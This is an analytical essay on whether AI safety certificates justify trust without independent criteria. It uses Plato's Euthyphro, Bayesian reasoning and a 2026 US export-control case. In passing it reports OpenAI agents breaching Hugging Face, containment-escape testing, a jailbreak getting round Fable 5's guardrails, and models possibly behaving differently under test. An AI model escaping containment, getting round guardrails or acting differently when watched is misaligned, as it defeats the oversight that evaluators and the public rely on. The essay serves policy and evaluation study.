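# Whether safety certificates for AI systems can justify trust without independent criteria

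## What a safety certificate is and who issues one

A safety certificate for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a public statement that a named system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. The issuer may be the company that built the system, a private auditor, an industry association or a public authority. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues count university degrees, energy certificates for household appliances and quality-management certificates for firms as other kinds of certificate. All are meant to narrow the gap between what insiders know and what outsiders can see. A degree, for example, gives an employer some idea of what a graduate was taught, and it can also make the student work harder. These benefits depend, as Cihon and colleagues point out, on certifying the right thing, since even a genuine degree may be in a worthless subject.

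Demand for such statements about AI grew quickly in 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) built by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the autumn, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had promised more work with outside evaluators. Executives of six technology companies had also signed a White House document that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, included a pledge to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

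A safety certificate is a declaration by an issuing body that an AI system is safe. What besides that body's word could justify trusting the declaration? Can it be trusted if nobody has defined beforehand, independently of the verdict, what "safe" requires?

### The vocabulary of checking

Technical standards distinguish between "evaluation", "audit" and "certification", terms that people who write about AI use almost interchangeably. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) sets out the vocabulary that two international standards organisations use for every kind of formal checking. It defines its central term, conformity assessment, as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, person, organisation or claim.

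An assessment begins with gathering evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing. Someone then reviews whether that work was adequate and decides whether it has shown that the object meets the requirements. A body issues a statement, which ISO/IEC call an attestation, only after that decision. Later checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it.

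An evaluation is part of the evidence-gathering stage. In AI, it usually means one or more tests of what a system can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR. Some evaluations measure ability in fields such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. The results alone do not determine the verdict. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking, its developer might sell it with restrictions or hold it back. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

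In an audit, the auditor collects information about the object and judges how far it fulfils the requirements. ISO/IEC note that someone must define those requirements before the audit begins, because otherwise the auditor would not know which information to collect.

In the strict sense, certification is an attestation by a third party, while a company that attests to its own product makes a "declaration". People ignore this distinction in ordinary speech, with some reason. When a developer announces that its model is safe enough to release, it asks the public to rely on the announcement much as they would rely on an outsider's certificate. Both can reasonably be called certificates, and whoever issues one a certifier, as long as the reader always asks who the certifier is. A label is the short form of a certificate, a mark on the box or web page, and it usually omits the certificate's requirements.

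An accreditation body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of checking. The Certification Working Group, made up of academics, auditors and company staff, gives the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada as examples in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). An accredited certifier can still certify a dangerous system, because accreditation concerns the certifier's general fitness for the work and nobody re-examines each verdict. Accreditation is also unsettled in AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discussed who audits the AI auditors; her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) listed who would license the auditors, and who would pay them, among the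 open questions for the next United States Congress.

ISO/IEC also sort assessments by who carries them out:

- A first-party assessment is the work of the organisation that provides the object, such as a developer testing its own model.
- A second-party assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest in the object. Customers are the obvious case, but the definition also takes in consumer groups and regulators who protect the public.
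- A third-party assessment is the work of someone independent of the provider who has no user's interest either.

If a company hires an outside consultant and controls the consultant's work, ISO/IEC still count the result as first-party. Whether the work of the "embedded" assessors whom AI companies began to invite in during 2026 counts as third-party therefore depends on who controls it. One of these assessors, Goodfire, analyses models inside OpenAI during training, and the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

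All of these definitions presuppose criteria, because they depend on the phrase "specified requirements". An attestation is defined as a statement that something fulfils those requirements, so somebody who says "this model is safe" but can't point to any requirement has given an opinion, not an attestation.

Certification places few limits on what the requirements can be. ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", and add that it can be detailed or general. They also allow the certifier to own the scheme that identifies the requirements. Suppose a certifier writes down in advance the requirement that "the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable", asks the developer, and certifies the model when the developer says yes. The model fulfils a stated requirement, but a reader of the certificate learns almost nothing about the model.

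The Certification Working Group complained that some early draft management standards for AI deliberately left the core meaning of "responsible" development unspecified, while others specified it in detail but not necessarily in line with what governments or societies wanted. The group argued that without agreed objectives, certifiers will not know what to look for and buyers will not be able to compare certificates. It wanted governments to set the objectives because it believed standards committees lack the legitimacy to do so.

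### Trust and trustworthiness

The usual argument for certificates is that they build trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, thought this was the wrong aim. One party gives or withholds trust, while trustworthiness is a quality of the other party, and people often misjudge it. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and he defrauded them, while parents who mistrusted the measles vaccine exposed their children to measles. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls measure trust but give no evidence of how truthful any doctor or journalist is.

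On O'Neill's account, trust is well placed when people give it to the trustworthy and refuse it to the untrustworthy. O'Neill therefore says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that more trust is not an intelligent aim. A certificate that makes the public more confident in an unsafe AI system therefore does harm, and so does the lack of a certificate if it scares people away from a safe system.

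People who want to place trust well need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation that bears on the particular claim they are judging. When the subject is too technical or too hidden to inspect directly, they need indirect evidence, which audit can produce. O'Neill said audit should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders a way to judge whether they do. A system can do one without the other. Her example was the medical consent form, which is so long and technical that patients sign it without understanding it. The doctors may be entirely trustworthy, but patients can't tell that from the form. Something similar seems true of the "system cards" that AI companies publish with new models. They often include evaluation results, but NPR found that they can give little detail about how anyone reached those results.

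Certifiers most often come under suspicion because of their motives. Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) describes one of the most common reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, which he calls encapsulated interest. I trust you because you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. But AI evaluators often most need to maintain a relationship with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its tools. Neither fact shows that an assessment is wrong, and METR's disclosure is some evidence of honesty.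 But members of the public have no continuing relationship with either organization, so they need a reason other than Hardin's to trust it.

The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, in which she included firms and government bodies. On that view, someone who uses a certified AI model mostly relies on the model and trusts the certifier. Jones allowed for artificial agents, so people may be able to trust some models too. A careful certifier can still be wrong about a model, and a model may behave well for years even if its certifier was careless.

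Checking cannot remove the need for trust altogether. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill argued that guarantees are always incomplete and that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. Accreditation bodies check certifiers, for example, but somebody then has to check the accreditation bodies. It is therefore unfair to reject a certificate just because it falls short of proof, but certifiers still need to offer evidence.

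### Two meanings of "independent"

When a politician or a company promises an "independent" assessment of AI, they nearly always mean that the assessor has no stake in the result. ISO/IEC split this into two properties of the assessor, independence (freedom from another party's control) and impartiality (freedom from bias or conflicts of interest).

The criterion for "safe" can be independent, as well as the body that applies it. It is independent if somebody fixes it before the verdict and the verdict could be wrong about whether it is met. "No one will come to harm from this dose" qualifies, because patients may fall ill even after the dose is certified as safe. "The committee is satisfied" does not, because the committee's verdict always matches it. The Certification Working Group asked for both kinds of independence when it defined certification as the work of an independent body that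 applies specified objective requirements. In public debate, people tend to focus on the body and forget the requirements.

Under arrangements OpenAI made in November 2026, it has something close to an independent auditor, but no independent criterion for the auditor to apply. The company gave staff of four outside organisations access to some of its models and internal records. One of them, METR, would examine the models' alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) and how well OpenAI monitors them. But OpenAI itself said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even an honest evaluator can therefore describe what it finds but has no agreed standard for judging whether it is good enough.

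OpenAI's own checks on containment are an example of the opposite case. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and sets teams of its strongest models to try to break out. The company has an obvious stake in the result, but a single escape would refute the claim that "the model cannot reach the internet", whatever the company had announced. Outsiders still lack assurance that OpenAI would tell them about an escape, or that it tried hard enough to produce one.

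### Who declares what at the end of 2026

Declarations about AI safety differ in what they cover at least as much as in who issues them. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to release, and in-house bodies may review or oversee the decision. Private certifiers mostly use standards for how an organisation makes and carries out its decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, is associated with AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluations. After testing OpenAI's Astra model, the nonprofit SecureBio reported how its evaluation compared with that standard. SecureBio had four business days, while an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1.

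Governments in the United States have so far mostly asked for information and promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines how California is implementing its law on transparency in frontier AI (the most capable models). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* discusses future auditors who would verify developers' safety protocols and their compliance with the law.

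| Who | What they declare | About what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI | The model may advance to the next stage, up to release | A model and its safeguards | OpenAI |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Findings, usually without a pass or fail | A model, or a developer's own checks | ITPro |
| Private certifiers, such as Schellman | The client meets a published standard | Mostly the client's management processes | Certification Working Group |
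| Industry bodies, such as the AI Evaluator Forum | The minimum conditions for an evaluation | The evaluation itself | NPR |
| Governments in the United States | What developers must disclose or have pledged to do | The developer's conduct | Ziosi and colleagues |

Of these five, only the developer announces that a particular model is safe enough to release. If a buyer reads that an AI company is "certified", the certificate may well be sound but cover only how the company runs its meetings and keeps its records, not the model itself.

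## The dilemma: certified because safe, or safe because certified

A buyer may ask a developer why a new model should count as safe. If the developer says the model passed certain tests, the buyer will want to know about the tests. If the developer says its safety board approved the model, the buyer will want to know what the board was looking for. In both cases, the developer's announcement seems to become irrelevant. Plato described this difficulty about 2,400 years ago in a dialogue about religion.

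### Plato's argument

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, a self-confident religious expert, outside a court in Athens. Euthyphro has come to prosecute his own father for murder and thinks that piety demands it, so Socrates asks him what piety is. They eventually define the pious as what all the gods love and the impious as what they all hate. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

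Euthyphro doesn't understand the question, so Socrates turns to simpler cases, such as carrying. A jar on a porter's shoulder is a carried thing because the porter carries it, and nobody would say that the porter carries it because it is a carried thing. The translator Benjamin Jowett, in his summary in Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro*, says that the act comes before the state. In the same way, whatever is dear to the gods is dear to them because they love it.

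Socrates next asks why the gods love pious acts. Euthyphro readily answers that they love them only because the acts are pious. This answer defeats his definition.

If "pious" and "dear to the gods" are the same thing, as the definition says, then either phrase can replace the other. Euthyphro says the gods love the pious because it is pious. After the swap, the gods love what is dear to them because it is dear to them, which repeats the mistake about the jar. The other statement is that what is dear to the gods is dear because they love it. After the swap, the pious is pious because the gods love it, which Euthyphro has just denied. So the definition fails. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has only named something that happens to piety, that the gods love it, and has not said what piety is.

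Socrates' argument allows that the gods may be good judges of piety. They may love every pious act and nothing else, and a worshipper who could find out what they loved would then have an excellent guide.

The argument also depends on Euthyphro's concession that the gods love pious acts because they are pious. A believer can instead hold that the gods' love makes an act pious, and some later theologians held a similar view about God's commands. But if acts have no merit until the gods love them, the gods had no more reason to love honesty than fraud, and praising their judgement makes little sense.

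### The same argument about certificates

Nobody appears to have published this argument about AI certificates. The application made here is new, so critics have not yet had a chance to attack it. It runs as follows:

1. A system is a certified system because somebody certified it, just as the jar is a carried thing because somebody carries it.
2. Asked why it certified the system, a serious certifier answers that the system is safe, and points to facts about the system.
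3. If "safe" meant "certified", that answer would come to "we certified it because we certified it", which is no reason.
4. So a certifier that had a reason must mean something else by "safe".
5. Either there is some condition for being safe that the system could fail whatever the certifier announced, or there is no such condition.
6. If there is one, then the condition, together with the evidence that the system meets it, justifies trust. The certificate only reports them.
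7. If there isn't, any verdict would have been correct. The certifier could have passed every system it saw, or none, without making a mistake, so its verdict is no guide to how likely a system is to do harm.
8. Therefore the bare fact that a system holds a certificate never justifies trust in the system.

The argument follows Plato closely up to the fourth step. The later steps go beyond him, because he wanted to define piety, while a buyer wants to know whether to rely on a system. The conclusion requires that a report be worthless to its reader, and Plato gives no reason to think so.

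### A report can still give its reader a reason

A thermometer reading of 39°C doesn't cause a child's fever, but it gives a parent a good new reason to call a doctor. The fever justifies the treatment, and the reading justifies the parent's belief that the child has a fever. Concluding that certificates never justify trust because they only report safety confuses these two kinds of justification.

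A thermometer reading is a reason to believe a child has a fever because it would probably have been different if the child had been well. A thermometer stuck at 37°C is useless, even though it gives the right answer for most children on most days. Likewise, a certificate is a reason to believe a system is safe if the certifier would probably have refused to certify the system had it been unsafe. The strength of that reason depends on numbers such as the false pass rate, which is the share of unsafe systems that the certifier would certify.

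So the conclusion is too strong. A hospital manager who couldn't follow a single test of a model may still have an excellent reason to rely on it, because a certifier with a good record examined it and could easily have rejected it. She doesn't need to know the criteria herself, but she needs some reason to think the certifier's verdicts match the facts. The certifier's own assurance can't provide that reason, so somebody must have compared the verdicts with something else.

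This reply doesn't help a certifier if "safe" means whatever the certifier decides. A thermometer can be accurate or inaccurate because the child's temperature doesn't depend on the reading. If nothing could make the certifier's verdict wrong, there is no independent fact for the verdict to be accurate about.

The condition doesn't have to be written down, though. An experienced nurse may notice that a baby is falling ill before she can say how she knows. Her judgement can still be checked, since the baby either gets worse or doesn't, and a hospital could count how often she was right. A certifier without written requirements might be good at its job in the same way. But there is no comparable record to support that claim for AI, because nobody has judged thousands of frontier models and then watched what they did, as the nurse has seen thousands of babies and soon learned how each one fared.

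### Statuses that somebody really does confer

Some facts exist because somebody declared them. Two people are married once a registrar declares them married, and a driver has a licence because an office issued it. If safety were like this, "safe because certified" would be no more suspicious than "married because the registrar said so".

John Searle gave the standard account of such facts in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its huts. At first the wall keeps people out because it is high. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones, but everyone goes on treating the line as a boundary that outsiders may not cross without permission. The stones now keep people out only because people accept them as a boundary. Searle called this kind of function a status function. His general formula for assigning one is that X counts as Y in context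 C, as when pieces of printed paper count as money in the United States.

A certificate has a status function. It may entitle a company to sell a product, bid for a contract or pay a lower insurance premium, because the people concerned agree that it does. But if a model helps criminals break into computers, a certificate won't stop them, because they haven't agreed to anything. In the same way, a line of stones that a tribe treats as a border won't stop attackers from outside the tribe.

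Ásta's *Categories We Live By* (2018) offers a more precise way to analyse conferred properties. Ásta asks who confers the property, by what act, under what conditions, and what further feature, which she calls the base property, the conferrers are trying to track. In baseball, a pitch that the batter lets go by is a strike if the umpire calls it one. The umpire is trying to track whether the ball passed through a zone above the plate. If he calls a strike when the ball was well wide of the zone, the pitch still counts as a strike and the batter may be out.

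An AI system is certified when an authorised body declares it so, much as a pitch in baseball is a strike when the umpire calls it one. The body tries to determine whether the system meets the requirements, usually because meeting them is supposed to make harm unlikely. If the body errs, the system remains certified until somebody withdraws the certificate. But no committee can make a system unlikely to cause harm by declaring it so, and a mistaken certificate leaves the likelihood of harm unchanged.

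Certification can still change that likelihood through ordinary causes. A developer may fix its model to pass, which lowers the risk, or a customer may stop supervising the model because it passed, which raises the risk. In both cases, people change the risk by what they do before or after the verdict, and anyone could in principle measure that change, so neither case supports the idea that the verdict itself makes the system safe.

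Using one word for both kinds of property causes confusion. A statute might define a "safe model" as one that a named agency has approved. Lawyers could then truthfully say that every approved model is safe, but newspaper readers would take them to mean that approved models rarely hurt anyone.

### Acceptable risk and fair procedures

A better defence of "safe because certified" starts from the fact that nothing is free of risk. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. He distinguished measuring risk from judging safety, two activities that the word "safety" conflates. Scientists measure risk by estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Judging safety means deciding whether anybody should have to put up with a risk of that size, and scientists have no special authority to decide that.

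Suppose two engineers agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping somebody shut down a hospital's computers. One thinks this risk is acceptable, given what the model does for medical research, and the other doesn't. They could test the model for another year without settling their disagreement, because they disagree only about whether the risk is acceptable. If "safe" includes a judgement of this kind, then perhaps the judgement helps to make the model safe.

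John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) helps to show how far this can go. Rawls distinguished procedures by whether anyone can say what the right outcome is without running the procedure:

- In perfect procedural justice there is an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to reach it. His example is dividing a cake equally by having the person who cuts it take the last piece.
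- In imperfect procedural justice there is an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. In a criminal trial the right outcome is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, and even a trial without errors of law can convict an innocent man.
- In pure procedural justice there is no independent standard. If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets, then whatever distribution of money they end up with is fair, because they got there by fair bets.

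Estimating a model's risk is like the trial, because the model has some propensity to cause harm and an honest, careful certifier can still get it wrong. It is unlike cake-cutting, because no known test is sure to find every dangerous ability. The case for conferred safety must rest on the comparison with gambling. If a fair procedure settles how much risk is acceptable, perhaps whatever level it settles on is right.

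This is plausible for part of the question. Reasonable people would set the limit in different places, no fact shows that one in 50,000 is correct and one in 60,000 is not, and someone has to decide. But the gamblers' results are fair because the gamblers chose to play. Most of the people an attack on a hospital would hurt never agreed to take that risk, so the casino comparison can't justify a procedure that excludes them, and a developer's safety board excludes nearly all of them. It also remains to be settled who may lawfully set the limit on their behalf.

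Even a procedure that included everyone couldn't make every risk acceptable. If the majority in a fair town vote chose to let a factory poison the wells of one street, the residents of that street would still have a legitimate complaint. So the limits on which risks a procedure can make acceptable must come from outside the procedure.

Lowrance's definition makes the limit on acceptable risk a matter of judgement, but not the measurement of whether a model meets it. Suppose a fair public process sets the limit at one in a million per year, and a certifier then passes a model whose real risk is one in a thousand. The certificate is wrong, even though the limit was set fairly.

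### Who checks the criteria?

The argument so far has relied on independent criteria, but a sceptic can ask where those criteria came from. If a committee wrote them, then trusting the certifier depends on trusting the committee, and that trust needs justifying too.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the general form of this worry in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973). To sort good apples from bad ones, you need a mark of goodness. But to check that you have the right mark, you need to know already which apples are good. Chisholm saw three ways to respond. A sceptic gives up, a "methodist" starts from a criterion and accepts whatever it implies about cases, and a "particularist" starts from clear cases and works out a criterion from them. Chisholm was a particularist. He admitted that this begged the question against the other two, but thought they were no better off.

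The circle can be vicious in practice. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied physicists at work, described a case in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and other laboratories built detectors to check. When they found nothing, Weber's side could say that their detectors were bad. A good detector finds the waves if they are there, but the physicists disagreed about whether they were there. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that the experiments alone could not end it, and that physicists ended it partly by judging one another's competence and credibility.

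He also described a case in which the regress didn't arise. Physicists who built one kind of gas laser often had trouble getting it to work, but they could tell whether they had succeeded, because concrete smoked when a working laser's beam hit it.

Claims about AI systems fall on both sides of this contrast. "This model can break into a well-defended computer" is like the laser case, because we can see whether the model gets in. "This model has no hidden aims" looks more like the case of gravitational waves in 1970. A good test for hidden aims would detect the models that have them, but there is no agreed list of such models to try it on. A certifier should therefore say which sort of claim it is making, because a criterion can be precise and fixed well in advance even when nobody can check that it picks out the right models.

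Still, it is possible to escape a circle like this. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of how scientists learned to measure temperature without a thermometer they could already trust. Relying on a mercury thermometer means assuming that mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing that assumption requires comparing the mercury's expansion with the true temperature, which can't be known without a thermometer.

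On Chang's account, people began with their own sense of hot and cold, which was crude but mostly right. On that basis they accepted the first thermoscopes, glass devices that showed whether something had grown warmer or colder but gave no number. Thermoscopes were more consistent than human skin, so people came to trust them when the two disagreed. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cold to a hot one, but a thermoscope shows the same level in both cases.

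The next step was to find fixed points for a scale. The boiling point of water varied with the vessel and with how vigorously the water boiled, so in 1777 a Royal Society committee under Henry Cavendish recommended that instrument makers use the steam above the water, whose temperature varied less. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without assuming in advance which type was right. He checked whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers.

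Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. None of these standards had a firm justification when people adopted it. But they were more than somebody's say-so, because each could conflict with other things people had reason to believe, and when it conflicted badly, somebody changed it.

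Criteria for AI could grow in the same way, and clear cases are already accumulating. Every certifier can now check its criteria against the Hugging Face breach, and any criteria that would have passed OpenAI's agents as safely contained need changing. The comparison with temperature is only partly hopeful, because thermometry had about two centuries to develop and water boiled in 1850 much as it had in 1650, while AI developers replace their models within months. Water also behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, which may not be true of an AI model under test.

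A certifier can't excuse an unsupported verdict by pointing out that all criteria are ultimately uncertain. Even the first thermoscope had an independent check, since its readings could conflict with how hot or cold something felt to the hand.

### What people mean by "arbitrary"

Critics of a certificate often call it arbitrary, a word with at least three meanings. An arbitrary decision may be *without reasons*, as when an official tosses a coin. It may be *unconstrained*, meaning that no choice would have counted as wrong. Or it may be *conventional*, meaning that people had to settle on one of several choices that would have worked about equally well.

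Having a reason for a decision is different from being constrained in making it. An official who approves one company's model because she admires its founder, and blocks another's because she dislikes its founder, has a reason for each decision, but nothing constrains her. In a fair lottery for school places, the organisers are constrained even though nobody has a reason to prefer the child whose number comes up. They would plainly do wrong if they gave the place to another child.

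Conventions are often harmless. Countries differ over which side of the road to drive on, and neither side is better, though ignoring the local rule is dangerous. A threshold in a safety test can be equally harmless. Suppose a certifier refuses any model that completes more than 20 out of 100 set hacking tasks. Nobody can prove that 20 is a better limit than 19 or 21, and any limit would leave some developer just on the wrong side of it. But the number of tasks a model completes is a matter of fact, so if the certifier passes a model that completes 35, others can see that it has broken its own rule.

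A conventional threshold is harmless only within the range that the reasons leave open. If models that complete five of the tasks are already helping criminals, a threshold of 20 is a mistake, even if it is called a convention. Timing also matters, because a certifier that picks 20 after learning that its client's model scored 19 is disguising an unconstrained choice as a convention.

Plato's dilemma is a problem for verdicts that nothing constrains, but not for thresholds set by convention. Verdicts without reasons are rarer than this objection suggests, since nearly everyone who issues a certificate has some reason for doing so. It is harder to establish whether anything could have shown them to be wrong.

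### The American release restrictions of 2026

A real case is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause bars using the order to authorize compulsory licensing.

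Ten days later the government used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models. These were Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and Fable 5, a version with extra guardrails for public use. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern.

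The reason, Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, was that Amazon had told the government about an apparent jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's guardrails to reach the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said other publicly available models had similar ones. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. The same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners the administration had approved. The administration had asked for this restriction. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models.

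Dean Ball attacked the whole process in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argued that the supposedly voluntary scheme had become a licensing regime in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get the licence. He thought officials could not have named the safety standards or practices that would make them comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

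Ball knows the subject well, having worked in the Trump White House and helped write its AI Action Plan. But he also had a stake in it, because when he complained about limits on GPT-5.6, he was about to join OpenAI, which makes the model. On 18 June, eight days before the essay, he told Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), that he would lead a new team there, Strategic Futures, and help shape the company's policy on frontier AI. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), an announcement by his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, gives 6 July as his starting date. The essay opens with a disclaimer that it doesn't represent any OpenAI view, official or unofficial. OpenAI also objected, telling reporters that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI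 models* quotes Altman, who accepted extensive safety testing but didn't want the government "picking the customers".

People without Ball's connection to OpenAI made similar complaints. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reproduced. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues, as Ball did, that the scheme was voluntary in name only.

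Official statements mostly support Ball's point that requirements were missing. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but didn't mention any standard that the model had met. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, his letter to the company recorded Anthropic's pledge to deter and address security risks and its agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide* reports that Anthropic also called for a shared industry standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and was building one with Amazon and others. Both sides were thus still discussing how to judge such cases after the government had blocked and then cleared the model.

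An official might answer Ball that there were no requirements for a licence because there was no licence. That fairly describes the executive order, which sets a threshold for which models the government will look at but no result that a covered model needs to pass. But it doesn't describe what happened with Fable. The government had barred foreigners from using it, and Lutnick himself described its return as an approval.

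Ball's forecast was less accurate than his complaint. He expected the government to refuse every general release until it had some sort of safety standard. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a partial copy of the essay, is dated 26 June. Four days later, Commerce cleared Fable for general release although no standard had been published, so officials could evidently be satisfied without one.

The government acted on a report of a specific weakness, and Ghaffary and Eastland wrote that the key to lifting the controls was easing White House worries about people getting round the guardrails. Officials could check whether the weakness remained by trying the reported jailbreak again. But all guardrails can be beaten with enough effort, and no public document specified how much effort they had to withstand. If Anthropic was right that rival models had the same weakness, a fixed threshold would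 have caught them as well. Anthropic had a clear motive to make that claim, but the government could have answered it by publishing the threshold. As far as outsiders could tell, then, nothing constrained the government's decisions.

Lifting the controls was also a conferral in Ásta's sense. On 30 June it became lawful to offer Fable to foreigners because Commerce said so. A foreign company could rely completely on that legal status. The company had much weaker grounds for concluding from Lutnick's word "approve" that Fable was hard to misuse, because it couldn't tell what result would have led him to refuse.

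The framework the order called for was ready by early August, but the White House kept it private. People briefed on meetings about it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) surveyed the gaps.

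There is a decent argument for some of this secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could help malicious people evaluate and improve their own systems. A secret criterion can also be independent. If the National Security Agency sets a test and a pass mark before it sees a model, and sticks to them, it is judging the model by a standard that doesn't depend on its opinion of that model. But outsiders can't distinguish that agency from one that decides case by case. Developers are hardly better placed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that they will see results only "as appropriate" and have little means of contesting a designation.

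The argument for secrecy also doesn't justify everything that is kept secret. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so withholding the framework was a choice. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they face a review. That would make the designation easier to predict, but it wouldn't tell developers what a model has to do to pass.

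Car safety offers an alternative, in which government researchers run cars into walls with dummies inside and publish the data, so anyone can compare a car's reputation with its crash results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) drew this comparison in November, in a report on the small Commerce Department centre that assesses AI models. The centre had no permanent leader, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

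## How far a certificate should raise confidence

How much a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence depends on three numbers: how likely the system was to be safe before certification, how often the certifier passes safe systems, and how often it passes unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines them.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 AI systems to choose from and good reason to think that 800 of them are safe for its purposes, so it is 80% confident that any one of them is safe. A certifier passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, which means it passes 760 of the 800 safe systems and 40 of the 200 unsafe ones. Of the 800 certified systems, 760 are safe, so the hospital's confidence that a certified system is safe should rise to 95%.

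Another certifier passes 95% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones. It certifies 760 safe systems and 190 unsafe ones, so a certified system has a 760 in 950, or 80%, chance of being safe, the same as the hospital's estimate before certification. This certifier may work hard, and it rejects one applicant in 20, but the hospital learns nothing from its verdicts because they don't vary with safety. This is a numerical example of the worst case in Plato's dilemma, in which nothing constrains the verdict.

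The calculation is quicker with odds. An 80% chance that a system is safe means odds of 4 to 1. The certifier passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so a certificate multiplies those odds by 95/20, or 4.75. The new odds are 19 to 1, or 95%. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio, and a certificate is evidence of safety only if the ratio is above 1. Edelman derived this condition in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) for the seals that websites display to reassure customers.

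The table shows what the hospital should think after each verdict, always starting from 80%.

| Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Confidence after a certificate | Confidence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 20% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | 98.7% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 91% | 71% |

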